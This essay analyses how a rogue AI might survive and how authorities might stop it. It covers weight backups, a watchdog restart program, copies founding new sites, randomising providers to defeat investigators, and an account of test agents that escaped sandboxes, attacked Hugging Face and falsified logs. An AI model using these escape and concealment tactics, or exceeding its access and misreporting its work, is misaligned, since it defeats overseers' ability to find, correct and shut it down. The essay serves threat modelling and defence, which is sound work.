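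Models are becoming more efficient too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The minimum hardware needed to run a model probably shrinks more slowly, because much of the saving comes from designs such as the mixture of experts, which do less arithmetic per token but still have to keep all the weights in memory. The hardware can shrink only if the weights take up less memory. If developers fitted human-level ability into 40 billion parameters, a single gaming computer could run it, and tracking data-centre chips would no longer help much.

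Tracking chips would make a rogue AI's hardware easier to find, but the effect would be slow because tracking mostly applies to new chips. If every new chip could be tracked from some date, and the total stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, untracked chips would make up 40% of the stock after one year and about 6% after three. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and at the end of 2025 the world already had 20 million H100-equivalents, almost all of them untracked. Tracking would therefore not much hinder a rogue AI that needed only 16 old chips, but one that wanted a growing share of the world's compute would increasingly need tracked chips.

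The largest models may also keep growing, and the sites that train and run them are growing already. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An AI that had to match the newest systems would need more and more of the hardware that is hardest to hide, while one that only had to stay at the level of a skilled person would need less hardware each year.

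## What copying, backups and relocation change

A rogue AI that has found sixteen suitable chips still has only one place to run, so its opponents need to find only that place. It could make itself harder to stop by copying its weights, storing them as backups or sending them elsewhere. Human groups do similar things more slowly when they train successors, keep deputies in reserve and flee across borders.

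### Replacing a lost expert

Suppose the police arrest the one member of a smuggling ring who knows how to launder its money. The ring has to find a replacement, decide whether to trust them and teach them how its business works, which could take months. If a rogue AI loses the instance that handles its money, another instance can take over as soon as a machine is free.

To continue the job, the new instance would need notes from the old one, including passwords, the names of accomplices and which of them had started asking for more money. The file could be small, since 50 kilobytes holds about 8,000 English words, but it would be strong evidence if investigators found it. Careful criminals keep such information in their heads, whereas an instance has to store it for its successor because its working memory is lost when the power goes off. Encrypting the notes helps if the successor can get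 the key without the police getting it too.

Copies can also learn from one another. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI could copy itself to every computer it has access to and combine the experience of all its clones. He is explaining how AI might overtake humans, and he cites the fact that researchers already train large networks across many machines. This would be harder across hidden sites than within one data centre. An update to every weight of a 1 TB model is about 1 TB, and the sites would have to keep exchanging such updates without anybody tracing the traffic. Sending written advice takes far less data. An instance that discovers a cloud company with lax identity checks can tell the others in one sentence, as a human criminal also could.

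Copying therefore solves a shortage of skill but not a shortage of machines. When the police seize a server, the AI can replace the lost instance by copying another, but it needs other hardware to run the copy.

### Storing the weights

A 10 TB model fits on one large hard drive that costs a few hundred dollars, while the chips to run it would cost about $8 million. A rogue AI could leave copies with several storage companies, and perhaps a drive or two with accomplices, for far less than it would cost to set up another site to run the model.

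A raid that stops every running instance may miss all these copies. But to restart the AI, an accomplice or an ordinary program would then have to load one of them onto suitable chips. The program could be a few dozen lines long and run on the cheapest kind of rented server, where it would wait for a regular signal from the AI. If the signal stopped for a week, the program would log in to a prepaid account, rent the chips, fetch the weights and start an instance. Until then, it would look like millions of other small programs.

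This arrangement depends on the prepaid account. By the time the AI needs it, the cloud company may have closed the account, raised its prices above the balance or begun to ask for identification, and a simple program can't improvise. Each problem becomes more likely the longer the copy waits. Investigators who seize a running site might also notice the signal it was sending and trace it to the program. Unlike a fugitive, who can follow events and change plans, a stored copy depends on plans that an instance made before it stopped running.

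### Moving somewhere else

Moving a model takes at least as long as sending its file. The table compares a slow home connection (10 megabits a second) with a fast data-centre link (1 GB a second).

| What has to move | Slow home connection | Data-centre link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TB model | 3 months | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 TB model | 9 days | 17 minutes |
| 50 KB of notes | less than a second | less than a second |

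Even a 17-minute transfer of the weights is too slow for an AI that learns of a raid when the power goes off. It would have to send a copy beforehand, and moving would then take only as long as starting an instance from that copy. An AI that runs on an open-weight model may not need to send the weights at all, because the new site can download them from a public source. The old site then has to send only the AI's notes.

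Finding somewhere to run is harder for the AI than copying itself there. It needs a free minimum operating unit, which for the 1 TB model is sixteen H100s, and a way to rent or break into it. Finding both could take weeks, even if the network link is fast.

A smaller model can run on many more computers. The Slop's *AI Can Hack Computers and Clone Itself* (2026), a second-hand account of a test by the safety group Palisade Research, describes how a model from the Chinese company Alibaba spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, fits on a single high-end chip. After one instruction, it broke into each machine and copied itself there, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers ended the test with the last copy still running. The result is evidence that a small model can relocate by itself, but not that it could do so under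 pursuit, because the researchers were not trying to stop it.

### A model of sites that found other sites

A simple model shows how copying and relocation together could let a rogue AI survive. The model is only an illustration because nobody has measured the rates it uses.

A site is a separate set of hardware that runs the AI. Each site creates new sites at an average rate of *r* per month, and opponents shut down each site at an average rate of *d* per month. If *d* is at least as large as *r*, the AI eventually runs out of sites. If *r* is larger, the AI may last indefinitely, but it could still lose every site by chance.

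To find out how unlucky, start with one site and let *q* be the chance that this site and all its descendants die out. Sooner or later, either the site founds another or opponents shut it down. The shutdown comes first with probability *d*/(*r* + *d*). Otherwise there are two sites, and both lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

$$q = \frac{d}{r+d} + \frac{r}{r+d}\,q^2$$

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*r*, and the smaller one applies when *r* is greater than *d*. If the AI has *n* sites whose fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is

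$$\left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^n$$

Suppose an AI's sites create new ones twice as fast as opponents close them, so that *d*/*r* is 0.5. An AI with one site then has a 50% chance of dying out, and an AI with ten sites has a chance of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An escaped AI is therefore most vulnerable at the beginning, which is also when human groups are easiest to break up.

Now add a 30% chance that a single discovery exposes every site. The chance of elimination becomes

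$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.001 \approx 30.1\%$$

Almost all of that comes from the common-mode failure, as with the cells Wijk imagines. An AI with ten sites would gain far more by halving the risk of a shared discovery than by adding ninety sites.

Opponents can also win without such a discovery by closing sites faster than the AI sets them up, but this may be slow. Suppose each site sets up an average of 0.8 new ones a month and runs for an average of one month before opponents close it. Starting from ten sites, the AI would have about an 18% chance of still running somewhere after a year and less than a 2% chance after two years.

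Some of the model's assumptions favour the AI and others favour investigators. It assumes the risk to each site stays the same however many sites there are. If investigators could close only a fixed number a month, like the police in the model of Mexican cartels, the risk to each would fall as the AI grew. Hardware might also become harder to find as the AI grew, which would lower *r*. The model also leaves out stored copies, which might let an AI come back after losing all its running sites.

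### Shared flaws and captured copies

Finding one site is more likely to expose the others if they have more in common. If one instance falls for a fake offer of cheap server time, other copies of the same model probably will too. If its code has a recognisable style, investigators can search for that style elsewhere.

Spreading resources across copies doesn't remove this problem. A commenter on eggsyntax's *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about AI agents that copy themselves, imagines an agent that owns one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. It could give one successor everything, enough for about 500 million tokens of work, or create a hundred successors with enough for 5 million tokens each. The commenter notes that if a thief tricks one of the hundred out of its money, the other ninety-nine can carry on only if the trick doesn't also work on them. If the successors are identical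 copies, the same trick would probably work on all of them.

Flaws that the AI's copies share matter more once investigators have the weights and can rehearse the AI's escape. If the AI runs on an open-weight model, they can download the weights. Any notes they have seized would make the rehearsals more realistic.

Suppose the AI could use any of twenty cloud companies. Investigators who could watch only three, and had no information about which it would use, would have a 15% chance of watching the right one. If the captured copy chose one of the same three companies in 60% of its runs, watching those three would raise the chance to 60%.

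The AI can counter this method by using a random number to choose among all twenty companies. Investigators with a copy of the weights would learn that it chooses this way, but they couldn't predict which company it picked. However, the AI will sometimes land at an expensive or careful company that it would rather have avoided. It is also much harder to randomise a writing style or a blind spot that the AI doesn't know it has.

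Investigators may also lack the notes and recent history that shaped the rogue instance's choices, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that has escaped. Imperfect rehearsals could still help if they narrowed the search.

### Whether copies could trust one another

Despite these risks, copying gives the AI colleagues it may not have to vet. A human group has to worry that any recruit might inform on it, whereas an instance can judge another instance partly by considering what it would do in the same position. This works best soon after copying, because two instances that have spent a year on different tasks, with different notes, may no longer agree on their goals.

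Ordinary commercial training may already encourage cooperation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that OpenAI trains its models to work as subagents under a managing agent, and assumes that OpenAI rewards subagents for their team's performance. Redwood worries that models trained this way may be more likely to coordinate without permission and to pick up misaligned behaviour from one another. This tendency would help a rogue AI but also endanger it, because an instance that readily follows its peers will also follow a peer that investigators have captured.

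The instances would therefore need a way to tell a genuine colleague from a copy in police hands. A shared password works only until the police seize a site that stores it. *Proof of Collusion* considers a more elaborate method, in which AIs use cryptography to prove facts about how they make decisions without revealing anything else. It quotes an objection from someone called Nisan that such a proof shows only that the sender has an AI with certain properties, not that the sender is that AI. The police could use a captured copy to produce the proof and then act differently from how that AI would.

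In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs want to work together against humans. A commenter objected that companies would use AI to supervise their own AIs, probably quite effectively. The commenter added that each owner could inspect its own AIs, while AIs with different owners would have no obvious way to inspect one another. Karnofsky replied that effective oversight shouldn't be taken for granted and that his post was only about what AIs could do if they were hostile.

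The commenter then denied relying on powerful oversight techniques. AIs that wanted to cooperate would still have to be willing and able to do so, and nearly every proposed way for them to establish trust is "dual use" because it would also help the people overseeing them. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The commenter asked whether a human could then pose as an AI and ask about the plans, and whether the overseers would see the mailboxes. The commenter argued that the difficulty of creating trust between AIs is linked to the difficulty of supervising them, so a story in which trust is easy and supervision is impossible needs some explanation.

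This objection is strong where AIs belong to different owners, since each would need evidence about an unfamiliar AI. Copies of one model need less evidence because their dispositions start out much the same. But anyone who holds the weights can study those dispositions by experiment, so the objection still applies to copies. It is weakest for an AI that has already escaped and whose messages nobody has found, because no overseer can read them. Once investigators have captured one site intact, they may be able to read its messages and reply to them.

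### Three criminal networks that came back

Botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, give some idea of how copying works in practice. Each machine runs a copy of the same program, often without its owner's knowledge. The program can't plan and relies on the people who run the network to do so.

GameOver Zeus was a botnet built to steal banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites estimates that it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, and puts the losses at more than $100 million. Its machines passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server, so the police had no single machine to seize.

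The authorities took it over anyway, on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Gameover Zeus Cryptolocker* (2014). Every infected machine regularly requested instructions from others, and US court orders allowed investigators to redirect those requests to substitute servers. Because the machines all received orders in the same way, one operation cut the criminals off from the whole network. No police force could have found and closed half a million independent sites. Investigators also seized servers that controlled Cryptolocker, a program that locked victims' files until they paid, and prosecutors charged an alleged botnet administrator in Russia.

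The program remained on the victims' computers, but the criminals could no longer send commands to those machines. CRN's *DOJ: Cryptolocker Trojan Is Now Out Of Commission*, using Justice Department figures, reported that infections fell by 31%, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July.

On 10 July, about six weeks after the takeover, researchers found spam carrying a modified version of Gameover Zeus. As Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) explains, the new program no longer passed instructions from machine to machine. Instead, it generated 1,000 possible web addresses a day and tried them until it found one where its operators had put a server. The operators had lost their own network, but they could still buy services from other criminals. They sent the spam through one criminal botnet and hid their servers behind another, which a different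 gang rented out.

The new design was vulnerable to the captured-copy problem. The addresses depended on the date and a starting number, so anyone who had the program could work out future addresses and register one before the criminals did. Dell SecureWorks took over one address, and 177 infected machines contacted it in the next twelve hours. The researchers could count those machines but not command them, because encryption let the machines communicate only with their operators' servers. A rogue AI could protect its messages in the same way.

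*Bank-stealing malware returns after US crackdown* (2014) reported that the security firm Malcovery saw the new version as a sign that the criminals did not intend to give up. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* described the network as growing again, but the original network stayed under the authorities' control. The operators were still free and still had their skills and the program. Nobody could have confiscated every copy of the program's basic code, because it had leaked in 2011.

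A takedown that reaches every running instance of a rogue AI leaves none at large, unlike the gang's operators. If it misses a single site, the instances there can find out how the police got in, change the design and start again, as the gang did.

The other two networks also returned. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in an operation against the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and their partners seized the servers of LockBit, a gang that rented its ransomware to other criminals, and took over the website where it published stolen files. The gang had a new site within a week. Its administrator blamed out-of-date web software for the breach and claimed that backup servers without that software had escaped. If so, the backups survived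 because they differed from the machines the police broke into.

LockBit's business didn't recover as quickly as its website. The National Crime Agency reported in May that the monthly number of LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The gang depended on criminals who rented its software, and many of them had reason to wonder what the police now knew about them. A rogue AI would have the same difficulty with human accomplices. Restoring a backup would bring back its skills, but it would not recover lost accounts or its suppliers' trust.

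All three networks are well known partly because they came back, so we can't use them to estimate how often takedowns fail. But they do show that a network can recover from losing nearly all its machines if someone who can rebuild it is still free.

### Agents that borrow a model

A rogue AI with its own copy of the weights has to find chips to run them on. Some agents avoid this by using a company's model over the internet. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, works this way. It connects a language model to tools such as email and a web browser so that the model can carry out long tasks. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in the text files that hold its personality, instructions and memory. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the size of these files at about 50 KB, one twenty-millionth of a 1 TB model.

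In the essay's example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to the cloud service DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, it uses her account to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality files across and starts the new agent. The server can be cheap because it only has to store the files, send text to a model and act on the replies. In the earlier model, *r* could be very high.

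The agent's thinking still happens on specialised chips, but they belong to a company that serves many other customers. The agent no longer needs to find a free minimum operating unit, which was the main obstacle to relocation. But every step of its work now depends on the company, which can stop the agent by refusing its requests, even without finding its server.

An agent could respond by switching to another company's model. It might also split a suspicious task into innocent-looking requests. In March 2026, eggsyntax thought only the most advanced models were good enough for long-running agents, which gave the few companies offering them a powerful way to intervene. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, and by Epoch AI's measure they now trail the best closed models by only about four months. Many companies can rent out the same open-weight model, so an agent that loses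 access at one can try another. Authorities could still target the agent's money or the server that holds its files, or exploit security flaws in OpenClaw.

Some groups of agents may also become harder to stop after an attempt that only partly succeeds. A commenter on the essay compares this to antibiotic resistance, because measures that remove only some of the agents could leave behind the most resistant ones. The comparison is fair, since these agents can change by editing their own instructions. Partial measures can still be useful. If agents are stealing money, removing 90% of them prevents a lot of theft even if the rest are harder to stop.

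It is less clear that an agent remains the same agent when it changes models. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) tested this with an "awakened" persona that the experimenters had found on Reddit. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o until it readily adopted the persona. The persona then specified what a successor should preserve, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models produced 50 conversations from those specifications, and the experimenters used them to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o.

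They then showed the original persona two answers to each of 50 questions, one from itself and one from the successor, and asked which was its own. It was right 58% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. When the successor was a different company's model, Llama 3.3 70B, trained on the same conversations, the original was right 52% of the time. Both successors also had the persona's written instructions.

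However, when the alternative was an untrained GPT-4o with the same written instructions, the original picked the wrong answer 78% of the time. The test is reasonable evidence that a persona's manner can move between models, but poor evidence that its aims would survive the move or that it could pursue them as competently. A text file can contain instructions to evade the police, but a new model's training may make it refuse to follow them.

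An earlier episode with GPT-4o shows how much power the host has. In 2025, personas of this kind spread by persuading users to share particular prompts. OpenAI trained its models against them, rerouted suspicious conversations to a different model and, despite protests, removed GPT-4o from its chat service. The prompts are still available, and some people want to revive the personas, but pasting the text into another model generally doesn't reproduce them well. *Persona self-replication experiment* attributes OpenAI's success to its control of the weights and hardware, its willingness to train against the personas, and the lack of a refuge at other developers. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI would not have had that control over the weights and hardware.

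Using models from several companies would reduce a rogue AI's risk of common-mode failure, because a flaw in one company's model wouldn't affect agents that used another's. A flaw in software they all used would still expose them. But the agents would also be less alike, and so would have less reason to trust one another.

An agent could also combine the two arrangements. The same experimenters suggest that it might do its most incriminating thinking on an open-weight model outside any developer's control and send only narrow technical tasks to a stronger closed model. The closed model's owner would then see nothing that looked dangerous. But for the secret work, the agent would need either its own chips, which would be hard to find and keep, or a cloud company that rented it machines without asking what they were for.

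## Whether authorities would notice a rogue AI and act in time

A government or a cloud company can switch off a rogue AI's chips only if it knows which chips they are, has authority over them and is willing to accept the consequences. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape, but the two companies, both technically capable, still took a long time to work out what was happening and stop it.

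### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and the other was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent (a model instance with a task and tools) was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment without open internet access. OpenAI had turned off its usual product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

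Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages on a shared server that supplied them with software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

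The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover its response to the attack, so the dates when the company noticed and acted come from its own technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
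| 27 June | An alarm leads security staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared server; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
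| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

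It took OpenAI nine days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's machines to discover that the agents were its own. After staff looked into the alarm of 19 July, they stopped the running tests by the next day. Nearly all of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp that agents were using a message board, although another team had observed one in May. OpenAI owned the hardware and had evidence of the problem, but it hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

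OpenAI's first countermeasures also failed quickly. On 5 and 6 July, it took away the shared password agents had used and blocked the weaknesses it had found in the server. Two days later, agents were leaving messages by a different method. According to OpenAI, these agents ran on a model it had trained while the earlier message board was in use.

### What each company could see and switch off

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out serious alarms. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, changed its passwords and keys, and told the police.

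Hugging Face did all this without knowing which model it faced or who was running it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A company can remove intruders from its machines without identifying them, but removing the agents from Hugging Face didn't stop them elsewhere. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents at OpenAI broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different model and regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, which was possible because ending an instance doesn't undo what it has stolen or stored.

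The two companies connected their investigations partly by luck. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

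After that, stopping the agents was comparatively simple because the models ran on OpenAI's hardware, whereas police would have to find and arrest each of 700 human hackers. The agents had sent commands to machines at Hugging Face and to a server that another company's customer had rented, and they had stored files in a stranger's account. But those machines only carried out instructions, so the agents could no longer use any of the access they had gained once OpenAI stopped the models.

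However, even a developer searching its own machines took a while to find everything. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models, then found another version six days later. Nothing suggests that this version was attacking anyone. Hardly anybody used it, and a rogue AI on rented hardware would try to look much the same.

The companies weren't solely responsible for ending the attack either. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, including every central coordinator that they had identified, but they don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because so many agents had stopped and partly because the attack wasn't producing anything useful about the scorer.

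### What the incident can't show

If a rogue AI ran on its own hardware, no owner could investigate an alarm, recognise the AI and turn it off. OpenAI's agents also had little reason to move somewhere safer, because they were trying to get a passing score. An AI trying to survive would have tried to copy its weights to another site before anyone noticed, though it would have needed suitable chips there.

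It couldn't easily have taken all 700 instances along. If the research model were about as large as the 1 TB model in the earlier estimates, each set of 16 H100 chips could run 28 instances. Running all 700 at once would take 25 sets, or 400 chips, which would cost about $20 million to buy and house. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so these figures are only a rough guide. A single set could have kept the model running, but with only 28 instances.

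The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The entries they saw were meant to deceive the automatic scorer. The researchers found only small trials, and setting these up left traces in the record, but they couldn't rule out more skilful falsification. An AI that falsified its host's logs could make them much less useful for deciding which instances to switch off.

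However, OpenAI was running these agents with less supervision than it gives its products, and it believes the monitoring in its commercial service would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, the response to an AI that went rogue inside that service would be faster than the slow one in July. If the AI had left the service, the response would be slower than in July, because nobody would be monitoring its reasoning or keeping its transcripts.

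### How much a delay matters

OpenAI responded twelve days after the agents first accessed the internet on 8 July. Whether that would be too late to stop an escaped AI depends on how fast the AI can set up new sites.

The earlier model of sites that found other sites gives a rough answer. If an AI sets up sites twice as fast as its opponents close them, an AI with one site has a 50% chance of dying out. But that assumes the opponents start work immediately. Suppose instead that nobody closes any sites for a time *D*, measured in units of the average time one site takes to set up another. The number of sites at the end of the delay is a matter of chance, and averaging over the possibilities gives

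$$P(\text{elimination}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D}}$$

If a site takes a month on average to set up another, a twelve-day delay makes *D* equal to 0.4 and lowers the chance of elimination from 50% to 40%. A two-month delay lowers it to 12%, and a three-month delay lowers it to below 5%. If each site took only three days on average to set up another, a twelve-day delay would lower the chance to 2%, even if the AI's opponents then closed sites ten times faster than in the first case.

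These rates are invented, and the formula leaves out failures that hit several sites at once. But it shows why the AI's need for hardware helps the authorities even when they are slow. An AI that has to find 16 free chips for every new site will probably need weeks for each one, which gives the authorities time to notice. If suitable machines were easy to take over, the same delay by the authorities would be far more harmful.

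### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills that would determine this speed. Its *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) set AI agents 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running.

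RepliBench tested five models on 20 families of tasks that an AI would need to complete to replicate itself. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The models could rent servers and get weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. RepliBench concluded that they were not yet a credible threat of self-replication.

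The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries will pass such a test about half the time, if the tries are independent. Failed tries have no consequences in a test, but in the real world they could raise suspicion, for example at a cloud company that has already rejected nine applications with forged documents.

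Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report added that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. Both results predate the considerably more capable models of late 2026. Palisade Research's 2026 test of a newer model didn't reproduce real-world conditions either, because nobody tried to stop the model.

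The Hugging Face attack is in some ways better evidence than a test, since the agents faced a real company with real defences. They found working credentials, took over somebody else's rented server, and used a public website to pass commands to the machines they had broken into. They were impressive at breaking in, but Hugging Face cut them off two days after they first ran commands there. They also never had to pay for chips or keep their own model running against a host's wishes, so the attack doesn't resolve the institute's doubt about real-world replication.

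### Officials who didn't know whom to fight

A government that saw only the effects of an attack might not realise that an AI was behind it. The RAND Corporation explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants, including 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts.

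Each group played the US president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after officials had established that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

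The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. Any doubt about who was responsible would therefore give a rogue AI more time, especially if it could make its attacks look like a foreign government's. Insurgents more often want to be identified, because they need supporters and concessions.

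Participants proposed several measures that seemed worthwhile whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of essential services and military systems, isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down systems selectively. They wanted to know which systems were most vulnerable, which ones they could unplug and how doing so would affect the public. Private companies, some of them foreign, own or make most of what the government would need to switch off.

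By the second half of the exercise, many participants thought that an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible. That judgement depends heavily on the scenario, because RAND's team wrote it so that the agents were already everywhere and able to take control of factories. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how prepared officials are than of how likely a rogue human-level AI is to spread that far. Even experienced officials found that they had no plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down.

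One proposal is to decide beforehand who can shut down an AI. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests remote "kill switches" for whole data centres that developers, company leaders, board members and politicians could each use alone. It also suggests that the United States and China could hold switches for each other's leading laboratories. With more people able to act, a single complacent manager couldn't hold up a shutdown.

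But each extra person who can use a shutdown switch adds a chance of a mistaken or malicious shutdown. If 20 people held a switch and each had a 1% chance a year of misusing it or losing control of it, the chance of at least one such event would be about 18% a year. A hacker, or the AI itself, could also threaten to use a stolen switch. The post's more modest idea, to stop a process automatically when it uses too much compute, avoids some of these risks. It might have helped at OpenAI, where some agents worked for days on tasks they couldn't complete. None of these switches would affect hardware that didn't have one.

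### Measures of last resort

If authorities couldn't find the AI's hardware, they might consider attacking everything it could be using. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might try this quickly and without other countries' agreement: electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it.

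The strongest effects of a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls, which data centres often resemble, would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength. The explosions could do more harm to the power grid than to the chips in data centres.

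Shutting down the internet would require control over companies in many countries. One approach is to stop the largest network operators from telling other networks where to send traffic, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. Another is to shut down the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

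Authorities could also disconnect internet exchange points, the buildings where networks join, and the places where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, far too many to disconnect entirely. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. But no form of internet shutdown would remove an AI from a machine it was already running on, and the people looking for that machine would also have to work without the internet.

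He considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other would search for the AI and delete it. Tools independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might themselves be hard to control, but they would have a great advantage in computing power, since governments could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find chips where it could. The rogue AI's need for computing power would therefore help defenders even if they didn't know where it was.

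Vermeer's doubts about these options concern an AI much more dangerous than a human-level one. He assumes it threatens humanity in general and has spread around the world or soon will, and he suggests it might also keep running without human maintenance. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. A human-level AI would still depend on the grid and on other people's machines, so local measures are the most likely to matter against it.

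### What a shutdown would cost

The harm from a shutdown depends on how many machines the authorities have to switch off. A set of 16 H100s costs about $440 a day, using the earlier estimate of $800,000 per set and assuming it lasts five years. If investigators knew that a rogue AI was on one of 1,000 such sets and switched them all off for a week, they would waste about $3 million of hardware time.

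The customers might lose several times as much, but the government could compensate them. To treat human suspects the same way, the police would have to lock up 1,000 people for a week when 999 were innocent, which most democracies would forbid. So investigators can make many more mistakes when looking for an AI than when looking for an insurgent, as long as the machines they switch off aren't running anything vital.

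The advantage shrinks as the authorities shut down more machines. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1 trillion at the same price, and leaving them idle would waste some $550 million a day of hardware alone. Businesses also expect to gain more from the chips they rent than they pay for them, and some would have no quick replacement for the software that ran on them. Also switching off ordinary servers or the internet would kill people by interrupting payments, traffic control and emergency services. The authorities would then be harming a whole population to reach a few machines, as an army does when it blockades a city to starve out a small band of rebels.

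OpenAI's decisions in 2026 give some evidence of how much disruption a company will accept. On 27 June it could have stopped a single test with little disruption, but its staff advised against doing so. In early July, after agents had crashed a server that researchers needed, it held back its security tests for about two days. It accepted a larger disruption only after it had linked its agents to Hugging Face. It then banned the test, cut most of the connections between its research machines and the internet, and on 25 July stopped training and running both the research model and the models derived from it.

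That last decision shows that a leading developer will halt work on an advanced model once it has clear evidence of harm. But the company had never meant to release this model, and only a few of its staff used it, so halting it did not affect customers. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller role in the attack, and it stayed on sale. OpenAI points out that the commercial version has safeguards that the tests left out. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the company has not had to choose between stopping a rogue AI and keeping its main product running.

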